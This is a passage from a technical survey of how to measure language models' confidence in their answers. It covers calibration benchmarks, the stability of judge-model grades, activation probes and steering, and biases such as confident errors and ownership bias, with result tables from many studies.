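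They tested the weighted score on four classification tasks: two sets of film reviews, topics of questions on Yahoo, and the relevance of products to Amazon searches. Their main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC. To draw the curve, the software rejects the least confident answers first and computes the accuracy of the rest, and AUARC is the average height of the curve over all rejection rates. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B, with cost relative to giving a label and no confidence:

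| Score | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .713 | .661 | .235 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | .736 | .670 | .234 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four sampled confidences | .734 | .678 | .238 | 6.8 |
| Higher of two guesses, each with a confidence | .734 | .689 | .202 | 2.3 |
| Probability of the label | .723 | .623 | .283 | 1.0 |

Weighting raised AUARC by 2.3 points without extra computation, but AUROC rose by only .009 and ECE hardly changed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from breaking ties, and the scores remain about as overconfident as before. On the first set of film reviews, reaching 98 percent accuracy meant rejecting 28.1 percent of the reviews with the weighted scores, down from 39.7 percent without weighting. Asking for two guesses gave a better AUROC and ECE than weighting but took slightly more computation.

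The size of the gain also depends on how the curve is drawn. A score that takes only a few values gives only a few points on the curve, and many programs join them with straight lines, which include cut-offs that do not exist. Accuracy is set to 1 by convention once every answer has been rejected, so the last line rises towards perfect accuracy even though no cut-off produces the points along it. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods when the points were joined with straight lines (.808) and last when they were joined with steps (.683).

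Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which the table uses. Steps are slightly strict, because a developer can land between two of them by rejecting part of a tied group at random. But the straight line wrongly implies that rejecting answers at random from the most confident group would make the rest of that group more accurate.

All of this requires token probabilities. Without them, a developer can sample the stated number several times and average the results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging four replies raised AUARC from .771 to .790, at about four times the cost.

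### How well calibrated models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6 percent correct, but all but the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people.

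Ordinary questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test whose questions vary mainly in difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model must guess their age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. For a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2 percent on average when the actual probability was 9.6 percent. For 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent when it was 92.0 percent.

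The table shows six of the models. The slope comes from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence fell about as much as the achievable probability did, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changed.

| Model | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Slope | Multiples of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .538 | .534 | .025 | .092 | 18% |
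| GPT-o3 | .542 | .541 | .029 | .189 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .544 | .572 | .031 | .053 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .540 | .498 | .063 | .327 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | .545 | .598 | .085 | .604 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | .530 | .798 | .267 | .996 | 100% |

The first four are reasoning models and did much better than the other two. Across all 11 models, the correlation between stated and actual probability averaged .94 for reasoning models and .48 for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always gave a multiple of 5 percent and still had a fairly low ECE, so rounding isn't the main problem.

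However, a model can do well on LifeEval by estimating how widely ages at death vary, perhaps with help from life tables in its training data. That is different from detecting errors in its recall of a name or date, so a low ECE on LifeEval doesn't guarantee a low one on factual questions.

The most recent models with published figures of this kind were tested in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026). Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private four-option questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent would give a Brier score of .1875.

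Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both from early 2026, had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at .103. GPT-5 scored .117 at its standard reasoning effort, .121 at high effort and .141 at low effort. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at .367, although it was newer than most of the others.

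A Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it helps to compare each result with a constant forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7 percent of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7 percent every time, its Brier score would have been .143, and varying its confidence improved on that by .040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5 percent right and scored .105, against .208 for the equivalent constant forecast. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative about which answers were right, even though the two Brier scores are almost equal. This is only one person, and 200 questions is a small set.

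How refusals are scored also affects the comparison. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so those models' scores partly reflect a copyright policy.

### Numbers, hedges and token probabilities compared

In the largest comparison of formats, verbal hedges were a better measure of confidence than stated numbers or token probabilities. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used one prompt to elicit brief reasoning, an answer, a numerical confidence and suitable hedging. They compared the stated number, the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities, and the confidence that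 Llama 4 Maverick inferred from the hedges. Averaged over the 80 models, the hedges did roughly 10 percent better than the next-best measure on both AUROC and ECE.

Hedges may not be better in general. The token measure covered the whole generated reply, so it is not the same as the probability of a short answer after a fixed prompt. Small models often ignored the instructions, and Llama tended to rate such replies as uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, which gave small models a good AUROC without useful hedges. The researchers checked Llama's ratings only in a small experiment.

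Other results from the 80 models can help in choosing a model to score with. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models consistently improved their confidence estimates. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how good its confidence estimates were. For example, Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-4.1 but had some of the best results on all three measures.

In their other study, from September 2025, Tao and colleagues got more mixed results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table shows AUROC, with refusals to answer counted as zero confidence.

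| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, with a request to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .504 | .528 | .723 |
| GPT-5-mini | .759 | .808 | .808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .616 | .818 | .492 |
| Qwen3-235B | .510 | .697 | .527 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .497 | .573 | .560 |

Without a request to hedge, the wording of most of these models gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. Asking for hedges made the wording more informative for all five, though only slightly for GPT-5. A stated number was the most informative format for GPT-5 but was useless for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude was also better calibrated with requested hedges (ECE .196) than with numbers (.495). GPT-5's ECE was above .43 with every format.

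A developer can't safely choose a format by its reputation, but can ask for both a number and a verdict in words on the same few hundred labelled candidates and keep whichever ranks them better. The GPT-5 figures also show how much results depend on the questions. SimpleQA is hard enough for the hard-easy effect to produce severe overconfidence, so a good result on an easier benchmark is little evidence that a format will work well on obscure facts.

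### How stable judge grades are

A judge model's grades can also change when someone rewords its instructions. Subasic and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with five judge models, six types of judge prompt and 12 datasets. They used Claude 3 Opus to write four rewordings of each prompt, and human annotators confirmed that the evaluation task stayed the same. They ran the judges at a temperature close to zero, so little of the variation came from random sampling.

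The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was .89 when a judge graded the same items five times with one prompt. They report that it fell to .24 across the rewordings, although the averages they list by judge type and model come to .40. Both figures are far below the .80 that ten human annotators reached with the same rewordings.

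| Judge type | Average kappa across rewordings | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 1 to 5 | .47 | .20 to .85 |
| Support from evidence, 1 to 5 | .69 | .55 to .90 |
| Open-ended quality, 1 to 10 | .28 | .20 to .42 |

Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5, so some of the drop could come from one-point differences. But the differences were large enough that, when a correctness judge compared four models on a reading comprehension set, switching between prompt versions changed 43.3 percent of the models' rank positions.

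The correctness judge was given the true answer, so its task was closer to comparing two texts than to judging an answer without one to compare against. A judge used to measure confidence would not have the true answer. Subasic and colleagues did not test such a judge, but it seems unlikely to be more stable.

The judge model made a large difference. On correctness, gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of .85 and Qwen3-VL only .20, so it is worth testing several rewordings on the chosen model before relying on its grades.

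No wording was consistently best, so the obvious remedy is to average over several. On three datasets with human ratings, grades from the original prompt correlated with the human ratings at .42, .47 and .49, while grades averaged over five wordings correlated at .54, .55 and .54. Unlike for token scores, there is some direct evidence for using several prompts for judge grades, though using five takes five times as many grading calls.

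Subasic and colleagues prefer a stricter rule that accepts a grade only when more than half the wordings produce it, and its correlations were higher, at .63, .62 and .55. But this rule leaves out the items with no majority grade, which are probably the hardest. When they used the average for those items, the result beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. Plain averaging is the better choice for a developer who needs a score for every candidate.

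Grades can also be weighted by their token probabilities. If a judge gives a probability of .6 to a grade of 4, .3 to 5 and .1 to 3, the weighted grade is 4.2. This works best when the judge gives its grade immediately. If it reasons first, averaging the grades from several sampled traces is more informative, as with P(True).

### Using a different model as the judge

A developer can also give the question and candidate answer to a different model. The result may better predict whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't measure the first model's confidence. Suppose a small model has high confidence in a wrong date, and a larger model gives that date a 10 percent chance of being correct. That figure is useful for deciding whether to show the answer to a user, but it doesn't indicate how confident the small model is.

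The choice of judge therefore depends on the purpose. For filtering answers, the best judge is the model that most reliably separates right from wrong on labelled candidates from the same source. But a study of what a particular model supports has to use that model as the judge, even if it repeats its own mistakes when it checks them.

Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges on 400 examples from three datasets and found that their agreement varied by task. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two judges, was .82 on objective tasks, .68 on dialogue and .25 on summaries. Replacing one judge with the other would change few grades on objective tasks but many on summaries. Agreement doesn't show which judge is right, and the comparison did not test whether a model detects errors in its own answers better or worse than another model does.

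If there is a source text to check against, a much smaller model can score the answer. Chen and colleagues compared language models' confidence scores with those of entailment models, which are small classifiers trained to detect whether one text supports another. The entailment models matched or beat the language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. Their scores measure whether the source supports the claim, so a claim that repeats an error in the source will still get a high score.

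## Reading the score from the model's hidden activations

The scores covered so far come from the model's output. A probe computes a score from the activations instead, so it can pick up information about correctness that the model's words and token probabilities don't show. Scoring a candidate takes one forward pass and a trivial calculation. But the developer first needs a set of answers labeled for correctness and access to the model's activations, which usually requires an open-weight model.

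### Building a probe

The software puts the candidate answer after the reference prompt, in the same format as a reply from the model, and runs the model once. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token, a few thousand numbers long in a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Probes that score answers usually read the list at the answer's last token, because by then the model has processed the question and the full answer. If $h$ is this list, the usual probe is a logistic classifier:

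$$s(x, a) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight in $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses the same function $\sigma$ as the P(True) formula to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe leaves the language model unchanged and finds weights that push the scores of right answers in the labelled set towards 1 and the scores of wrong answers towards 0.

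The developer fits one probe per layer and keeps the one that ranks answers best on held-out questions. The final test needs a third set of questions, because choosing the best of thirty layers inflates that layer's score on the questions used to choose it. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from .80 to .97 for probes fitted to 11 models on TruthfulQA. In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46 and 75 percent of the way through the model.

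A simpler classifier works about as well. It averages the activations of the right answers and of the wrong answers, then scores a new answer by its distance from each average:

$$s = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{right}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{right}}} + e^{-d_{\text{wrong}}}}.$$

An answer whose activations are at distance 2 from the average for right answers and 3 from the average for wrong answers scores .73. Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best separated the labels, and their AUROC stayed within .02 of the logistic probe's. This method needs few labels. On the small model GPT-2, its AUROC was .69 with 25 labelled examples and .76 with 100.

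A probe works only for the model it was fitted to. When Cho and colleagues applied GPT-2's probe to the next larger GPT-2, AUROC was .59, compared with .68 for the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe performed at chance on GPT-2. The prompt and answer format also need to match those used in training, since small changes can change the score a lot, as with "Concave" and "Concave lens".

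### Choosing the training pairs

The training answers determine what the probe learns to detect. If most of the right answers belong to easy questions and most of the wrong ones to hard questions, the probe can separate them by detecting difficulty, which doesn't help it choose between candidate answers to the same question. Training on both a right and a wrong answer to each question prevents this, because topic and difficulty are the same for both.

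Ribeiro and colleagues used such pairs for programming tasks. They subtracted the activations for a wrong program from those for a correct program for the same task, which cancels much of what the task contributes. They then found the main direction in which these differences vary and scored new programs by how far their activations lie along it.

The source of the wrong answers also affects what the probe learns. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues warn that invented wrong answers are often improbable, so a probe may learn to detect improbable text instead of errors. If the probe is trained instead on the one answer that the model gives to each question, the right answers mostly come from questions the model knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the topic.

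To solve this, they trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with an incorrect one, picked at random from 200 more samples drawn at a temperature of 2. They didn't test whether this works better than the alternatives. The probe could also learn a shortcut, because the correct answer in every pair is the model's greedy answer. A probe that had learned only to detect greedy answers would rank answers much as their probabilities do, so it's important to compare the probe's ranking with the ranking by probability.

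A probe can predict correctness fairly well from the question alone. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They then made the same prediction from the activations of other models reading the same question. The other models' activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics.

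One reason is that the models tended to succeed or fail together, on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues tested only questions where two models differed, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but not on mathematics. The factual advantage was small, between .015 and .034 in AUROC for the original three models when the test was repeated with a larger fourth model included. Much of the signal in a question-only probe therefore reflects the question rather than anything private to the model. Like any measure of uncertainty about the question, such a probe also can't be used to choose between candidate answers.

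### How the probe compares with the other scores

*Inside-Out* remains the most complete comparison for candidates that answer the same question. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a book's author or a musician's record label. They chose these because each has only one right answer, which is hard to guess. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples, and added the dataset's answer if it was missing. A larger model from a different family labelled the candidates, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its labels by hand.

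Their measure, K, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. It is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. For the Volvo B58 question, which has eight such pairs, this table adds the geometric mean to the scores given earlier:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability | Geometric mean | P(True) | Probe |
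|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | .001 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | yes | .012 | .110 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | no | .761 | .873 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | no | .001 | .114 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | .036 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | .041 | ≈ 0 | .002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The geometric mean reverses one of those pairs by raising "BMW Group" from .001 to .114, just above "Volvo" at .110. "BMW Group" has more tokens, so the length adjustment raises it more. With P(True), "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in the 1,000 samples, ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, for a total of five pairs.

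The top scores rank in the same order in the average results. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than P(True), which had a higher K than either likelihood score. The probe's relative advantage over the best other score averaged 40 percent across the three models, but was only 14 percent for Llama, mainly because Llama's P(True) was good. The probe's large lead over the likelihood scores also makes it unlikely that it had simply learned to recognise the model's first choice.

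The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers to the same four types of question, while P(True) used no labels. The researchers removed overlapping facts from the training set, so the probe could not have memorised the answers. But it could have learned features of right answers that are specific to questions about spouses or record labels, and the experiment didn't test other types of question.

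Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
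| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, dataset's answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improves on greedy decoding by only 2.5 percentage points (12 percent in relative terms), and on picking the most probable answer by 1.4 points. Gemma has the largest gap in K but the smallest gain from selection. This can happen because a question can have hundreds of wrong candidates, and a right answer can score higher than most of them but still lower than one. The table doesn't include P(True), so it doesn't show whether the probe picks better answers than P(True) would.

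The samples contained no right answer for 56 percent of the questions, which was the larger obstacle. Adding the dataset's answer to the candidates raised average accuracy from 23.7 to 32.0 percent. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A probe can therefore identify right answers from people or other models that a measure of agreement among the model's own samples would miss.

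Other comparisons suggest that the probe's advantage depends on the task. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report AUROCs of .93 to .95 for P(True) on three ordinary sets of questions, and .91 to .97 for the distance-based probe. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to .48 while the probe scored .93. They attribute the drop to the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which the model confidently rates as true. The probe was trained on other TruthfulQA questions with correct labels, so it could learn to rate an answer as false even when the model rated it as true.

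Ribeiro and colleagues found that their probe ranked correct programs better than likelihood or stated confidence did. On the BigCodeBench programming tasks, picking the sample with the highest probe score raised the share of correct programs by 51.1 percent over the model's direct answer. Picking a sample at random raised it by 32.5 percent, so much of the gain didn't require a probe. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Probes could predict correctness for all six but weren't consistently better than the models' confidence scores.

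### Whether a probe works on new topics

In most tests, probes perform much worse on topics outside their training data, which suggests that they haven't found a general signal of correctness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and tested it on the others. Transfer generally failed, and worked only when the two datasets' probes had weights pointing in similar directions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below .5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The study calls this nearly orthogonal, but a similarity of .5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so some of these probes may still share part of their signal.

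Cho and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. Training on several datasets together, always leaving out the one used for the test, reduced the loss but did not remove it. The table gives AUROCs for four of the eight models in this experiment, with the last two columns averaged over the three datasets other than TruthfulQA.

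| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on new datasets | Trained on several datasets, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | .751 | .509 | .561 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .970 | .648 | .799 |
| Mistral-7B | .930 | .394 | .806 |
| Qwen2-7B | .901 | .660 | .905 |

Training on several datasets helped all five instruction-tuned models but did little for the three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are both smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

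Mistral's .394 is worse than chance, and the TruthfulQA probes scored between .18 and .47 on a fourth dataset, HaluEval. A new probe trained on HaluEval scored .99, so the activations did contain the information, but in a direction almost at right angles to the old probe's. Testing the old probe only on TruthfulQA would not have revealed this failure.

Transfer also varies by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far a probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. When probes trained on one of three datasets were tested on another, those for a Llama model kept 81 percent of this margin, which fell from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. The Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than this constant guess on new datasets, although Gemma's beat Qwen's on the datasets they were trained on.

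*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found mixed results in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on lies in a setting with inverted expectations scored about .28 on those five types. A probe trained on all the domains did well on every one of them. This shows that a common direction exists, but it doesn't test whether that direction works on a new topic, because the probe was trained on every domain in the test.

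Testing a probe on negated statements is a simple way to detect whether it has learned the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found early truth probes failed on negated statements, and that Marks and Tegmark suggested such probes may detect features that only correlate with truth in the training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the result depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while probes from the middle layers worked well on both. A developer who chose the earliest layer with a near-perfect score on plain statements would therefore get a probe that fails on negated ones.

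Researchers can also check how well a classifier predicts truth from a statement's wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained such classifiers on the datasets from Marks and Tegmark's work. On most of the datasets, wording predicted truth only slightly better than chance, so the original probes probably did not rely on wording alone. The evidence from transfer between datasets was less clear. In one test, the training statements said that one number is larger than another, and the test statements used "smaller" instead. The wording classifier got every test statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true statements. The probe for Llama-2-13B did almost as badly, with 7 percent accuracy, while the probe for the 70-billion-parameter version reached 55 percent.

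For a fixed reference prompt, the safest training data for the probe includes labelled answers from every topic the score will cover. If that isn't possible, the developer can train on several datasets and keep another whole dataset for the test, because a random split of one dataset doesn't show how the probe will perform on a new topic.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that transfers well may read information that has no effect on the model's answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes could decode correctness at places in the model where changing the activations made no difference to its stated confidence. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information. The score can still be used to filter answers, but it may not be the model's own confidence.

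The usual test is steering, in which researchers add the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B on 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56 percent without steering, 52 percent with the strongest steering towards "correct", and 61 percent with the strongest steering in the opposite direction. Steering in random directions changed the error rate by less than a percentage point, so the learned direction influences the answers, but the effect is small.

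Erasing the direction from the activations also reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier to about chance. But a linear classifier will fail whenever the information it needs is gone, whether or not the model was using that information, so this result provides little evidence about how the model produces its answers.

Steering had less effect on correctness in two studies of diffusion models. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), steering towards "correct" lowered the model's support for its own answer but left accuracy unchanged. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* also found no reliable improvement from steering. These directions may carry information about correctness without enabling the model to correct its mistakes.

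There is stronger evidence that confidence affects whether a model answers at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option questions, first with no way to abstain and then with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions in the second round. The calibrated probability of its first-round answer predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording did, though the prediction was far from exact, with a pseudo-R² of .106 (0 means no improvement over using the average abstention rate). GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 percent.

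To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and on 25 where its preference was weak. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction didn't simply separate right answers from wrong. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2 percent of the time without steering, 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence, and 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence. With fewer abstentions, accuracy on the answered questions was somewhat lower, at 53.7 percent compared with 59.2 percent.

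The researchers attribute 67 percent of this effect to a shift in probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26 percent to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. The first figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a model always picks its most probable option, shifting these probabilities changes its choice almost by definition. The steering direction also came from the contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may include a general willingness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

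Another experiment changed the instructions instead of the activations. The models were told to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first round still predicted which questions they would answer. But they did not follow the rule exactly. When GPT-4o was 80 percent confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 percent, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent.

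Kumaran and colleagues also fitted probes to Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58 percent of the variance in its calibrated probability and 39 percent of the variance in its stated confidence, but they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only .59, slightly below the calibrated probability's .62. Any further information about correctness in the activations did not help predict when Gemma would abstain. Its decisions about whether to abstain therefore seem to depend on its confidence, even when that confidence is wrong, rather than on hidden knowledge of the right answer. This doesn't contradict *Inside-Out*, because the probes in that paper read the activations after a candidate answer, when the model had more to evaluate.

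## Where self-assessment goes wrong, and tests that show it

A model can only judge an answer with what it has learned, and both its training and the wording of the request affect the judgement. A low AUROC shows that a score is poor but not why. The causes need different remedies, so each is worth testing for. Most of the tests need only a few hundred labelled answers.

### Errors the model makes with confidence

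A model that has learned a false claim will usually also judge that claim to be true. Suppose most of the training text about some invention credits the wrong person. When asked for the inventor, the model might give that name a probability of .8, and about eight samples in ten would repeat it. P(True) and stated confidence would probably be high too. These scores all draw on the same false information, so their agreement adds little evidence that the name is right. Using a fixed reference prompt doesn't help either, since the error comes from the training text.

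Models can also be confidently wrong about things they know. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that models gave despite knowing the right one. Between 9 and 43 percent of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The result held over a range of certainty cut-offs. Right answers generally had higher certainty than wrong ones, but a stricter cut-off would also reject the many right answers with low certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found such errors, and the existing methods it tested did little to reduce them.

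A fixed reference prompt is more likely to expose an error when the model has learned the right answer, because the wrong answer may no longer score highly without the generating prompt. A developer can look for the cause of an error by asking the plain question several times. If the right answer often appears, the generating prompt or chance probably caused the error, but if the wrong answer keeps appearing, the model has probably learned it.

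Recent models still make confident errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on attributing three pieces of writing, one of them by a seventeen-year-old. Three of the models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct attributions, where guessing would average one, yet they stated 73 to 88 percent confidence. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model, got 94 percent right but stated only 67 percent confidence. Three texts are far too few to generalise from, but some models' errors were consistent, so sampling those models again would tend to repeat the mistake.

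Testing for confident errors requires correctness labels from outside the model. The developer counts how many wrong answers pass the cut-off. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are wrong, and a cut-off of .9 accepts 300 answers, including 24 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers is then 8 percent. The developer next checks how many of those 24 errors a second score, such as P(True), rejects, and how many right answers it rejects with them. If P(True) rejects only two of the errors, it adds almost nothing to the first score.

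Having a different model assess the answers may catch more errors, but Ashuach and colleagues found that models often fail on the same questions. The test set should also include some common misconceptions, because a score that works well on ordinary questions can fail on them, as P(True) did for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA.

### Favouring the model's own answers

A model may give its own answers higher scores than equally good answers from elsewhere. Kim and Kang tested whether this happens when a model states its confidence. They placed an answer after the word "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability that the answer was correct. The prompt didn't say who had written the answer.

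The most useful comparison covers 9,359 cases in which the model had got the question wrong. Its own wrong answer received .044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, while the correct answer received only .036 more. The model's own mistake therefore received slightly more confidence than the correct answer. When the model had got the question right, its own answer and a differently written correct answer received almost the same confidence.

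Kim and Kang compare this result to the self-preference that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng described in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), where judge models graded their own outputs higher than other models' outputs. But a model can favour its own answers without recognising them. It normally writes answers to which it assigns high probability, and it may rate a claim as true for the same reason. Kim and Kang also cite Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), who link self-preference to how familiar a text is to the model. If probability rather than recognition explains the .044, the result is another case of a model rating its own false claim as true.

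Telling the model that it wrote the answer has the separate effect of raising its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each option in four-option MMLU questions. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's turn. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the calibration error were when the option appeared in the assistant's turn.

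| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +.158 | +.098 | +.076 |
| Stated percentage | +.181 | +.179 | +.112 |
| Seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" | +.268 | +.261 | +.222 |

Familiarity can't explain these differences, because the same options appeared in both turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect ownership bias. Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. They found the same pattern on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and open-ended questions, where the average increase in confidence ranged from .075 to .196.

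The effect varied greatly between models. With stated percentages, the increase was .015 for Llama 3.1 70B and .354 for Qwen3 30B. Some of the increase could come from a difference in wording, because the request for a percentage used the words "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's turn, which lowered ECE but didn't necessarily make the scores more informative. Only one option in four was correct, so confidence should have averaged 25 percent per option, or totaled 100 percent per question. The average total per question ranged from roughly 198 to 315 percent with the answer in the assistant's turn and from 135 to 243 percent with it in the user's turn. With confidence that far too high, almost any change that lowered every score would improve ECE.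 The user's turn is still the natural place for candidates from mixed sources, and every candidate should go in the same turn.

To test for self-preference, a developer can collect questions that the scoring model and another model both got wrong, with different answers. The two sets of wrong answers should receive about the same average score. If the scoring model's own answers score higher, the developer can repeat the comparison using only pairs with similar log-probabilities after the reference prompt. If the difference disappears, familiarity or agreement is the likely cause. To test for ownership bias, the developer can score the same hundred candidates in both turns and compare their order as well as their average score.

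### Confidence that hardly depends on the answer

Much of a model's stated confidence in an answer can come from the question alone. Kim and Kang compared the confidence given to the dataset's reference answer with that given to another model's wrong answer in 12,540 pairs. The reference answer received only .056 more confidence on average. It scored higher in about 32 percent of pairs, the same in 46 percent and lower in 22 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, the reference answer wins 55 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

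The same models' stated confidence did better when they rated their own answers to different questions (AUROC .702), apparently because it was higher on easy questions than on hard ones. Some answers marked wrong may be acceptable, which could explain a little of the weak result. In 412 pairs where the benchmark itself listed the wrong answer as incorrect, the difference rose to .083.

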